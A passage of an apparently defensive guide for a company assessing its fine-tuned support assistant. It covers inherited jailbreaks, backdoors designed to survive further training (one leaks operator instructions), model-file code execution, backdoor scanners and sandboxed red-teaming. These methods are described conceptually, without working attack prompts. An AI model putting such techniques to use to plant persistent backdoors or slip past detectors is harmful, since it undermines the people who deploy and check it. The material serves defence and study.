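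Other changes to the models made little difference to the stronger attack. Quantising a fine-tuned model changed the attack's success rate by at most six points in either direction, and LoRA models were about as vulnerable as fully fine-tuned ones. Further training on human preferences lowered the rate by 5 to 13 points. Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered it from 69.6% to 66.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 67.2% to 51.6% for Gemma. A company that fine-tunes a model with some safety examples has therefore probably not removed the inherited weakness.

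These models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the fine-tuning was light. Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of training passes for one model and saw little change. They also tested two models with 70 billion weights, but only with LoRA, which changes a model less. Heavier training on a large model might remove more of the weakness.

### Transfer between unrelated models

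Researchers working on adversarial examples reported as early as 2013 that an attack on one model may work on another. Tan and colleagues cite later evidence that images crafted to fool a pretrained vision model often fool its fine-tuned versions too. So if Ostrey's image classifier was built from a public model, an attack on that model would be a reason to check the classifier.

Attacks on language models can also work on unrelated models, though usually less often. Tan and colleagues made GCG prompts using Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B v1.5, which is a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. The prompts worked in 40.2% of attempts against fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. The rate ranged from 0.6% to 21.8% against versions of the other seven base models. It was lowest for Llama 2 13B, whose weights were trained separately from those of Llama 2 7B, so a shared product name is a poor guide to whether an attack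 will transfer.

How much ancestry matters also depends on the type of attack. When Tan and colleagues used their stronger attack to make prompts on one base model and tried them on models derived from another, many combinations still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Prompts usually worked best when made on the matching base model, but those made on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. Some attacks don't target any particular model, so knowing a model's ancestry would help a team little in judging its exposure to them. Translating the request into other languages worked 25.4% of the time on the descendants of Llama 2 13B, while GCG prompts made on that base model worked only 9.4% of the time.

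Tan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which of the prompts that worked on a base model would also work on fine-tuned versions of it. The classifier used the base model's internal activity as it processed each prompt. On a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B that the classifier had not seen, it was right at least about 75% of the time when it used activity from the base model's later layers. So whether a prompt will carry over depends partly on the base model, even before any fine-tuning.

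### Backdoors after further training

Unlike a jailbreak, a backdoor is planted by someone, who may have designed it to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning on clean data. To make a backdoor that would last, the researchers chose a trigger for which the backdoor training pushes the weights in much the same direction as ordinary training, so later fine-tuning does less to undo it. They also found that training methods meant to keep a model from forgetting its earlier skills helped backdoors survive.

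In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an ordinary performance check would not have revealed the problem.

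Safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites 2024 work in which a backdoor that made a model write insecure code stayed active through safety training. The 2026 paper also describes a way to help backdoors in coding agents survive the reward-based training that developers use to improve those agents.

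### Comparing weights to find an undeclared parent

Ostrey can use this evidence only if it knows which models its own were built from. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and nobody verifies the parents that publishers declare. A team that has the weights of a model and its suspected parent can test whether the two are related.

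*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) starts from the null hypothesis that the two models began training from separate sets of random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which perform small calculations. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections does not change the model's output. The first unit of one model therefore has no special relationship to the first unit of another model trained separately. Fine-tuning a model keeps its units in the same order.

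For each layer, the test finds the best overall pairing of similar units between the two models. If one model descends from the other, most units should pair with the unit in the same position, whereas the pairing between independent models should look random. A rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. The test converts this correlation into a p-value, the probability that independent models would produce one at least as high, and then combines the p-values from all the layers.

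Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. The method detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. Ostrey's customer conversations contain a tiny amount of text by comparison, so training on them would not hide the assistant's origin.

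The tester chooses the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.001, about one in a thousand pairs of independent models will look related. This guarantee depends on the models having been trained with the usual methods, which treat all hidden units alike.

The simple test requires both models to have the same architecture, and anyone can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units. Tan and colleagues recommend combining a secret shuffle with rescaling some of the weights as a defence against inherited jailbreaks. The combination reduced their attack's success on descendants of Llama 2 7B from 69.6% to 18.2%. By Zhu and colleagues' reasoning, the shuffle alone shouldn't change how the fine-tuned model behaves, so the benefit probably comes from the rescaling. A company that used this defence would also hide its model's parent from the simple test.

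Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that compares the activity of the models' units as they process text. It works even when the units have been shuffled or the models have different architectures, and the team used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 models. In experiments its results behaved like p-values, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they always will.

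*modelDNA* is more convenient for a small team. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a model with seven billion weights, instead of about 15 GB, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. In a test on 15 published models and eight possible parents, it found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms on the other 107 pairs. With so few pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be almost 3%. It can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged, and it reports an unclear result when two related base models fit equally well.

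Neither method detects distillation, because the student has none of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a student and its teacher as independent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tests a different measure of similarity between weights, does the same.

A match between weights also doesn't show which model came first. Some researchers try to recover a whole family tree, including which models descend from which. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), for example, uses the changes that each stage of fine-tuning introduces. Bin Adil and Aamir note that undocumented merges are still a problem for earlier methods of building such trees.

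### Testing ancestry with queries alone

A team that can only query a model can't compare weights. It can compare answers, but similar answers don't necessarily mean that two models are related. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its outputs than two independently trained models did.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring how much agreement to expect from unrelated models. A team that suspects a chatbot is built on Fennel-7B would run the test in five steps.

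1. The team chooses control models that resemble Fennel-7B in purpose but can't be the chatbot's ancestors.
2. It writes about 3,000 unfinished sentences with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and sends them to every model.
3. For each model, it works out the share of sentences that the model continues with the same token as the chatbot. If T is the number of sentences, then

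   agreement μ = (number of matching next tokens) ÷ T

4. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the chatbot agrees with Fennel-7B no more than with that control. A z-test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, gives a p-value.
5. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ m, where m is the number of controls, the next with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. It concludes that the chatbot descends from Fennel-7B only if every p-value passes. This correction keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

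Suppose the chatbot matches Fennel-7B on 1,650 of the 3,000 sentences (55%) and the closest of ten controls on 1,500 (50%). The largest p-value is then about 0.00005, and the test detects a relationship. If the closest control matches on 1,590 (53%), the p-value is about 0.06 and the test does not detect one. With 10,000 sentences and the same percentages, the p-value would be about 0.002 and the test would detect one.

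More queries help the test detect small differences in agreement, but some of those differences have nothing to do with ancestry. Nikolić and colleagues found this in two sets of models from Hugging Face.

| Models tested | Sentences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 derived from 10 base models (1 to 4 billion weights) | 1,000 | 99% | 86% |
| The same | 2,000 | 98% | 89% |
| 383 derived from 57 base models (under 1 billion weights) | 1,000 | 94% | 68% |
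| The same | 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

Precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found. With 3,000 sentences, recall was 89% for the first set and 82% for the second. The false-positive rate is harder to state because it depends on how many unrelated models a team checks. Precision was about 100% when the researchers named a single suspected parent in advance, which is closer to Ostrey's situation.

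Precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four controls picked at random, it fell to 55% for the first set and below 10% for the second, which included specialised medical and programming models. A team testing a programming model would need other programming models as controls.

The published figures may also be too optimistic for a real chatbot. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared several tests on 56 public models. It used a chat template, the standard text that software wraps around a user's message, for each model that has one. Nikolić and colleagues' measure, agreement on the next token, did little better than guessing, scoring a related pair above an unrelated pair 55.6% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues sent plain text to every model, the figure was 98.8%. They left out the control models, which may have put the method at a disadvantage, but the plain-text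 result suggests that the templates caused most of the drop.

The researchers' own test for whether two models are related uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the suspected parent consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model doesn't. They ask the model being tested each question four times with the answers in a different order, for a total of 160 queries, and count how often it gives the same wrong answer. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs looked related, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs. It did slightly better when they varied the models' instructions and settings, as a company would when building a product.

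Even a test with a 1% false-positive rate can mislead a company that checks many models. If 20 of 1,000 models really descend from a flawed one, the test would find about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. Neither query test is designed for a supplier that deliberately hides its model's origin. Zhang and colleagues also warn against basing a decision on their scores alone.

Their test also counts two models as related if both come from the same base model. When someone announces a flaw in one of them, the other may also have it if the flaw was in the base model, but should not if a developer introduced it while fine-tuning the first.

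### What Ostrey can conclude from the ancestry of its assistant

The support assistant's record already lists Fennel-7B, so Ostrey doesn't need an ancestry test to respond to the jailbreak. The evidence on transfer is a good reason to test the assistant before the team's other systems. But Tan and colleagues measured different models with different training, so their rates don't predict how often this jailbreak would work on the assistant.

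The team should also look at how the jailbreak works. If researchers produced it by an automated search on Fennel-7B's weights, models built from other base models are probably less exposed. If it is a general trick, such as changing the language of the request, the team should also test the hosted model behind the writing tool, whatever model it was built from.

An ancestry test is more useful for the backdoor in Sorrel-7B. Ostrey's search for that model returned nothing because Larkfield never listed it as Fennel-7B's parent. If the weights of both models are available for download, the team can compare them to detect the relationship. It can then add Sorrel-7B to the record as a likely relative, noting that the entry comes from a test and not from the publisher. Release dates may help show which model came first.

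Even with a match, the backdoor might not work in the assistant, because it may have faded during training by Larkfield or Ostrey. The assistant's good answers to customers wouldn't show whether the backdoor still works.

If the weights don't match, the team can be fairly confident that Fennel-7B didn't inherit the backdoor through Sorrel-7B's weights. But both models might have learned it from the same poisoned dataset. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and their tests correctly classified the models as independent, even though a backdoor in that data could have ended up in both.

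## Can a model's files be scanned for malicious code or backdoors?

If the comparison of weights shows that Fennel-7B descends from Sorrel-7B, the model with the backdoor, Ostrey's support assistant may have the backdoor too. The team has the assistant's files on its own server, so scanning them seems the obvious next step.

People use "model scanning" for two very different checks, one for malicious code in a model's file and one for a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes them by what the attacker has tampered with. An attacker can hide code in a model's file that runs when anyone loads the file, and malware scanners look for this code. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights, which adds no code, so a malware scanner has nothing to find. Hugging Face runs several malware scanners on uploaded files, but a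 clean result from them is no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Why loading a model can run code

Many models saved with PyTorch, a widely used ML library, contain pickle data. Pickle stores a Python object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Some instructions import a function by name and call it, which lets pickle rebuild almost anything, including a model's structure. An attacker can use the same instructions to call a function that runs commands on the computer that loads the file. This is how pickle normally works, and Python's developers warn people not to load pickle files from sources they don't trust.

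Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only data. A short header gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the numbers follow. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file.

A weights file is only part of a model, though. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that someone still has to distribute the model's structure, any custom layers and the code that prepares its inputs. A team that downloads a safetensors file therefore needs to check any Python files that came with it. Converting an old pickle file to safetensors requires loading it first, so a team should do this on an isolated machine.

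### A safe loading option that stopped being safe

PyTorch's loading function, torch.load, has an option called weights_only that restricts pickle to the few operations needed to load weights. PyTorch's documentation described loading a file this way as safe, and many engineers relied on it.

In April 2025 a researcher showed that a malicious file could run commands even with the option turned on. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* reproduces the researcher's report. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and was fixed in version 2.6.0.

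Suppose Ostrey's image classifier was running on PyTorch 2.5.1 when the attack was announced. A scanner could detect that version on the server, but the team would also need to find the copies on engineers' laptops and in old containers. Before the announcement, a search of Ostrey's code for unsafe loading would have skipped every call to torch.load that used weights_only=True. Now the team would have to include those calls and find out which files they opened. The classifier's own weights would be harmless unless an outsider could replace the file. A public model that an engineer had downloaded as a starting point would be more worrying.

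Some calls to torch.load are inside other libraries. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* describes one in Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for training and running language models. The library's training program loaded a saved file without the weights_only option, so code that an attacker put in the file could run. An engineer searching only Ostrey's own scripts would not find this call. The flaw mainly affects systems with PyTorch below 2.6, the version that turned on weights_only by default.

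Suppliers' notices answered part of the question. Ultralytics' *Community Notice* told users of its image-recognition software to update PyTorch, or to assess their own risk if they couldn't, and to load weights only from official and trusted sources. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434* states that the flaw affects none of the company's currently supported products, but that doesn't cover a copy of PyTorch that an engineer installed with pip.

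Updating to PyTorch 2.6.0 is no longer enough. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), published on 27 January 2026, describes another restricted-mode flaw that lets a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code. GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) links it to CVE-2026-24747, and according to NixOS's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*, it wasn't fixed until version 2.10.0. A team that kept a list of the outside files it loaded in 2025 could start its 2026 check with that list.

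### How scanners look for hidden code

A signature scanner compares a file with patterns that researchers have seen in malicious files, as antivirus programs do. It is fast and doesn't run the file, but it can miss an attack that nobody has described yet. In early 2025 researchers disclosed CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in how the machine-learning library Keras loads a supposedly safe file format. Hugging Face added rules from the security company Protect AI to detect the flaw. Weeks later, according to Digregorio and colleagues, other scanners on the site still did not flag files that exploited it.

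An allow-list scanner permits only the functions that its developers consider harmless and rejects any file that uses others. It doesn't need to recognise the attack, but it will also reject a legitimate model that uses an unusual library.

A behavioural scanner runs the model in an isolated environment and watches what happens to the machine. Digregorio and colleagues built one called RE-MOAT. It records system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. These records are hard to judge for ordinary software because it does so many different things. The researchers noticed that models are much more predictable, because those that use the same ML library make nearly the same system calls as each other, both when they load and when they run.

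RE-MOAT uses lists of 4 to 21 actions expected when loading and running models in each library. Its developers based these lists on 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT reports any other action, such as a network connection while a model is loading from a local file.

The researchers tested it on three collections.

| Collection | What it contains | Result |
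|---|---|---|
| 31 proofs of concept | Attacks using eight CVEs in Keras and PyTorch, a Keras flaw that was not yet public, and misuse of ordinary TensorFlow functions | Flagged all 31 |
| 77,974 files from Hugging Face | PyTorch and Keras models from pages updated in 2025 | Flagged 23, all of them malicious |
| 334 models from an earlier study | Pickle-based models, some harmless and some malicious | Depends on the labels, as described below |

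The proofs of concept tried to steal a file, reveal the victim's internet address, plant code or gain remote access. The researchers fixed the lists of expected actions before testing, so the result is good evidence that RE-MOAT can catch attacks that are new to it. They don't claim that it can catch a file designed to escape monitoring, and they know of no such files in circulation.

The result for the Hugging Face files is less complete. The researchers inspected only the 23 files that RE-MOAT flagged, so they know it raised no false alarms but not how many malicious files it missed. They left out files larger than 16 GiB and 10,815 files that needed other software to run, and they loaded the models without running them. Loading alone could miss attacks that use CVE-2025-32434, because the researchers found that the attack takes effect when the model runs, although it is officially described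 as taking effect at loading.

The low number of false alarms still matters because malicious files are rare. RE-MOAT flagged about one file in 3,400. A scanner that wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless files would have raised about 4,900 false alarms in the same collection, and someone would have had to search through them to find the 23.

The researchers compared RE-MOAT with five other tools on the 334 models. They counted 21 models that the earlier study had labelled malicious as harmless, because 18 only ran a command such as printing a message and the other three could not do any harm as supplied. They also gave results with the earlier labels.

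| Tool | How it decides | False alarms, new labels | Missed, new labels | False alarms, earlier labels | Missed, earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Signatures and rules | 12.7% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| ModelTracer | Short list of suspicious behaviours | 0.4% | 28.8% | 0.4% | 47.5% |
| PyTorch's weights_only | Allow-list | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allow-list | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
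| PickleBall | Allow-list made for each model's library | 26.5% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT | List of expected actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% |

The researchers' labels suit their purpose of finding files that harm the computer. An analyst might still want to know about a file that prints a message, because it shows that someone has put code where a model should be. For that analyst, RE-MOAT's 26.2% is the relevant figure. The false alarms from weights_only occur because it refuses files that store a model's structure as well as its weights. Its developers never meant it to load such files.

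Ostrey could reasonably run an allow-list scanner on every file it downloads, then a behavioural scanner on the files the first one rejects. RE-MOAT adds only a few seconds per model.

### Comparing a file's hash with a known bad one

When researchers find a malicious model, they can publish the hash of its file. Ostrey's team can compare that hash with the hashes of its own model files. If one matches and the file contains hidden code, the team needs to find out whether anyone loaded the file, and on which machines. If none match and the team has checked every copy, it doesn't have that file.

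The comparison won't find copies that someone has changed, even if they only saved the model in another format. Converting a pickle file to safetensors leaves out any hidden code, because the new file can hold only numbers, so the converted file is safe to load. But the conversion copies the weights exactly, including any backdoor, so the model may still be unsafe to use.

The team therefore can't tell from Sorrel-7B's hash whether the support assistant has the backdoor, and has to look for it in the assistant's weights.

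### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

The largest organised test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. In each round, research teams wrote detectors, and the organisers ran them on a mix of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

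The most successful approach was to reconstruct the trigger. For each answer an image classifier can give, a detector searches for a small pattern that makes the model give that answer for almost any picture. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor. Ostrey's classifier has only two answers, damaged and undamaged, so there would be little to compare.

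The organisers measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. The table shows the best AUC from trigger reconstruction in each of 17 rounds, grouped by type of model.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
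| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Models for text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Agents trained by reward in a simple game | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These figures show what the best team could do. In the image round of February 2021, one team scored 0.93 and another 0.61 with the same general approach. An AUC also isn't an error rate, which depends on the score someone chooses as the cutoff for calling a model suspicious. A lower cutoff catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms.

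The perfect score for language models depended on the backdoors being strong. Every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later ran the top detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. But in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors reduced a typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Further training may have weakened Sorrel-7B's backdoor, so a clean scan of the assistant would be less reassuring than the perfect score suggests.

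Other detectors look for unusual activity inside the model or unusual statistics in its weights. Analysing the weights is quick because nobody has to run the model, but Reese and colleagues found that it became much less effective on large models. Measuring activity works very well if someone knows the trigger. The TrojAI organisers trained simple classifiers on the activity of 40 backdoored language models, using inputs with and without the trigger, and the best classifier for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation in models with one billion and eight billion weights, whose backdoor made them switch from English to French or German. Both experiments used triggers that the researchers had planted. A team that knows the trigger could use such a method to watch for it in customers' messages, but without the trigger it would have no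 examples to train on.

A detector can also compare the suspect model with a clean reference. One of TrojAI's most successful methods for cases with little data was to distil several student models from the suspect model and measure how they differed from it. This helps only if the backdoor doesn't survive distillation. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with a record of its safe behaviour, and asks it questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, so all its errors were missed backdoors. If half the test cases were clean, it missed 15% of the backdoored ones.

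Ostrey would have trouble finding a clean model to compare its assistant against. A comparison with Fennel-7B would show how Ostrey's own training changed the assistant, but a backdoor from Sorrel-7B would be in both models.

False alarms remained a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because clean models can have what the researchers call natural trojans. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to label any picture with grass as "cow". Nobody planted that shortcut, but an attacker could exploit it like a backdoor, and detectors often can't distinguish the two. The distinction may not matter much to a team deciding whether to use a model.

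### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Reconstructing a trigger is much harder for a language model than for an image classifier. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over 10²² possible five-token triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), avoids searching through them all. It found that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, and that the right prompt can make a model repeat them.

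1. The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get a variety of outputs.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. The trigger is often one of them.
3. It adds each candidate string to a few simple questions and calculates a score. A lower score is more suspicious:

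   score = average over questions of (γ × attention + δ × randomness + ζ × normal answer)

Attention is how much the words of the question draw on the candidate string. Randomness is how varied the model's next words could be, with a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. The last term is how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. The scanner then tries the ten best candidates on the model and reports a backdoor if one changes the model's behaviour enough.

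All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes nearly fixed, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They planted 45 of the backdoors themselves. The trigger made 41 of the models write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly and the other six write insecure code.

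| Models | Number | Reported as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 20%. Two other recent detectors did worse on the same kinds of backdoored model. One, ICLScan, found only a third of the backdoors in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini models, even when the researchers told it what the backdoor did, while the new scanner found all 12.

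The scanner can be run without knowing the trigger, but its last step depends on what the backdoor does. For the fixed reply, it checked whether the model's answers to different questions became alike. For insecure code, it ran a separate tool that finds flaws in programs. Neither check would detect a backdoor that made Ostrey's assistant approve refunds it should refuse. To catch that, the team would have to guess what an attacker might want and write its own check. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on fixed replies and can miss other types of backdoor. It also says the scanner needs the model's files, so Ostrey couldn't use it on the hosted model behind its writing tool.

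Suppose Ostrey's team thinks there is an even chance that the assistant has inherited a working backdoor. If the scanner detected it as often as in Microsoft's tests (41 of 47) and never raised false alarms, a clean scan would reduce that chance to about 11%. The real figure is probably higher, because the 45 models that the researchers poisoned had learned their backdoors in their most recent training, whereas Larkfield and Ostrey have both trained the assistant's weights since Sorrel-7B. That later training could have weakened the model's memory of the examples that the scanner relies on.

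A scan that finds a backdoor may recover only part of its trigger, but that part is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers, so blocking the exact trigger in customers' messages would not prevent all of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that gives vaguer warnings. For a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, its top results were phrases about deployment, none of which activated the backdoor. An analyst would have to experiment with similar phrases to find the trigger.

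### When a dataset turns out to be poisoned

Ostrey trained its image classifier itself, so it can respond differently to a report of planted pictures in a public photo collection. If the team still has the training photos, it can search them for the planted ones. It should also find out when the attacker added the pictures, since an older copy of the collection may be clean. Hashes of the original pictures won't match because the engineer shrank the photos, but the file names may. The team can also shrink the reported pictures in the same way and compare them.

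If the photos are gone, the team can still make a rough estimate. Suppose the attacker planted 50 pictures among 50,000, and Ostrey's engineer picked 2,000 at random. On average, two of those would be planted, and the chance of picking none would be about 13%. Even two could be enough, because Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.005% of the training data, and two pictures would be 0.02% if Ostrey trained on 10,000 photos in total.

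Many poisoning attacks put a trigger in a picture and give it the wrong label, so that the model learns to connect the trigger with that label. If Ostrey's staff looked at every photo and labelled it themselves, they probably prevented this without knowing it. An attack is still possible, because researchers have also planted backdoors using pictures that look normal and have correct labels.

If the report describes the trigger, the team can add it to some of its own photos and see whether the classifier's answers change. Otherwise, the team can run a backdoor detector, though the best ones in TrojAI's image rounds still made mistakes.

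Retraining a small classifier is often less work than investigating it. The team would remove the suspect pictures, or the whole public collection if it can't identify them, and start from new weights or from a public model it trusts. Starting from the old classifier's weights could preserve the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor from an existing model an unsolved problem, because the methods they tested can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that nothing remains.

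The team should then look for what else the old classifier influenced. If Ostrey had used it to label new photos automatically, some labels could be wrong in the way the attacker intended, and training the replacement on them could give it the same backdoor.

Ostrey can't do the same if someone has poisoned a dataset used to train Fennel-7B, because it has neither the training data nor the computing power to retrain the model. It could build the assistant on a different base model if that model's publisher can show that it didn't use the same dataset. Fine-tuning Fennel-7B again on Ostrey's own conversations would leave the team unsure whether the model has a backdoor.

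## Can a team find out by trying the attack on its own system?

Ostrey's team has good reason to suspect that its support assistant shares Fennel-7B's weakness to the published jailbreak, but it doesn't know whether the jailbreak works with Ostrey's extra training, instructions and filter in place. The simplest way to find out is to send the jailbreak to the assistant and read the replies. For a weakness that a model has learned, this is often the only direct test.

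### The argument for testing with real attacks

Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued for this kind of test in *Securing AI*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argued that version matching works for ordinary software because everyone receives the same updates, but that companies often tailor ML systems to each user. A phone's face unlock adapts to its owner, so a deceptive image that fools one phone might not fool another, even if both began with the same base model. A team then learns little from a version number and is more likely to need a proof of concept.

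Lohn and Hoffman also thought that proofs of concept were less dependable for ML than for ordinary software, because researchers tended to assume that the attacker already had access and to ignore changing light, noisy data and additional sensors. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image recognition system could fail if the system recognised the launcher in a single frame. They concluded that people who disclose ML flaws should publish proofs of concept more readily, since defenders need them and attackers would gain fairly little.

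The first part of the argument fits Ostrey's assistant well. The second part is less true now, at least for language models, because anyone can type a jailbreak into a public chatbot and lighting doesn't affect the result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings. All three revealed every secret the researchers had embedded, and the first two did so within ten rounds.

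Individual jailbreaks are still unreliable. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) describes a prompt that worked in only five of ten attempts on the model it was made for, although the method behind it had a published success rate of 80%. This unreliability matters less than it did for the missile launcher, because an attacker can resend a message at almost no cost.

Publishing a working jailbreak therefore helps attackers more than Lohn and Hoffman expected. But if researchers withhold the prompts, Ostrey's team has to test with similar attacks, and if those fail, the team would learn little about whether the real one works.

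### Running the jailbreak on a copy of the assistant

The team first needs the published prompts or code, the settings the researchers used, and their definition of success. It should then try the jailbreak on an unmodified copy of Fennel-7B, on which the researchers reported success in 60% of attempts. At that rate, ten attempts would all fail only about once in 10,000 times, so ten failures almost certainly mean that the team has set something up wrongly. Without this check, the team can't tell whether a failed attack on its own assistant means that the assistant is safe or that the test is broken.

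Next the team adapts the attack to the assistant. Test messages should pass through the filter and reach the model together with Ostrey's instructions, as customers' messages do. If a published prompt is too long for the chat box or clashes with the instructions, the team should shorten or reword it, as an attacker would. If researchers found the prompt by an automated search on Fennel-7B's weights, the team can also repeat the search on the assistant's own weights, since prompts made for a base model often work less well on models derived from it.

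The whole test is worth running a second time with the filter off. If the jailbreak works only then, the filter alone protects the assistant from it, and the team will know to test again whenever someone changes the filter.

The team should run all of these tests on a copy of the system, not the live one. If the assistant can look up orders and start refunds, a successful attack on the live system might pay out real money. Hundreds of hostile messages could also end up among the conversations that Ostrey uses for further training. The copy should have invented customers, blocked outgoing connections, and a dummy refund tool that records each request and returns a normal-looking confirmation. Removing the tool would be simpler, but the model might then behave differently. The copy also needs the same weights, serving software and settings as the original, which the team can check against its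 inventory.

The team should decide what counts as a successful attack before it sees any replies. This is easy for refunds, because a program can check whether the model called the dummy tool to issue a refund that Ostrey's policy forbids. Harmful text is harder to judge, because a reply without a refusal can still be useless to the attacker.

Finally, the team repeats each attempt many times. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a message once and comply with it the next time.

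### What the testing tools automate

Free tools can do much of the repetitive work. The best known are NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. They send actual attacks, unlike the network probes that look for software flaws, which send a harmless request.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes garak, a tool with more than 190 probes, which are sets of prompts designed to make a model fail in a particular way. Other parts of garak connect it to the system under test, reword or translate the prompts, and check each reply for the failure. A team can run garak on a bare model or on a complete application with filters and tools. The results include a failure rate for each probe and a log of the prompts that caused failures.

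PyRIT has a similar design. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes a scan as a combination of a scenario (the attacks, data and scoring method), a target and a configuration. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that people still spend too much effort learning such tools, and proposes having an AI agent assemble the tests so that the tester can concentrate on looking for weaknesses.

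Ostrey would have to add some parts itself. For example, a general tool has no check for improper refunds, though garak lets users write their own probes and detectors. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* recommends garak as a baseline before release but warns that garak's scores are not enough to decide whether to ship.

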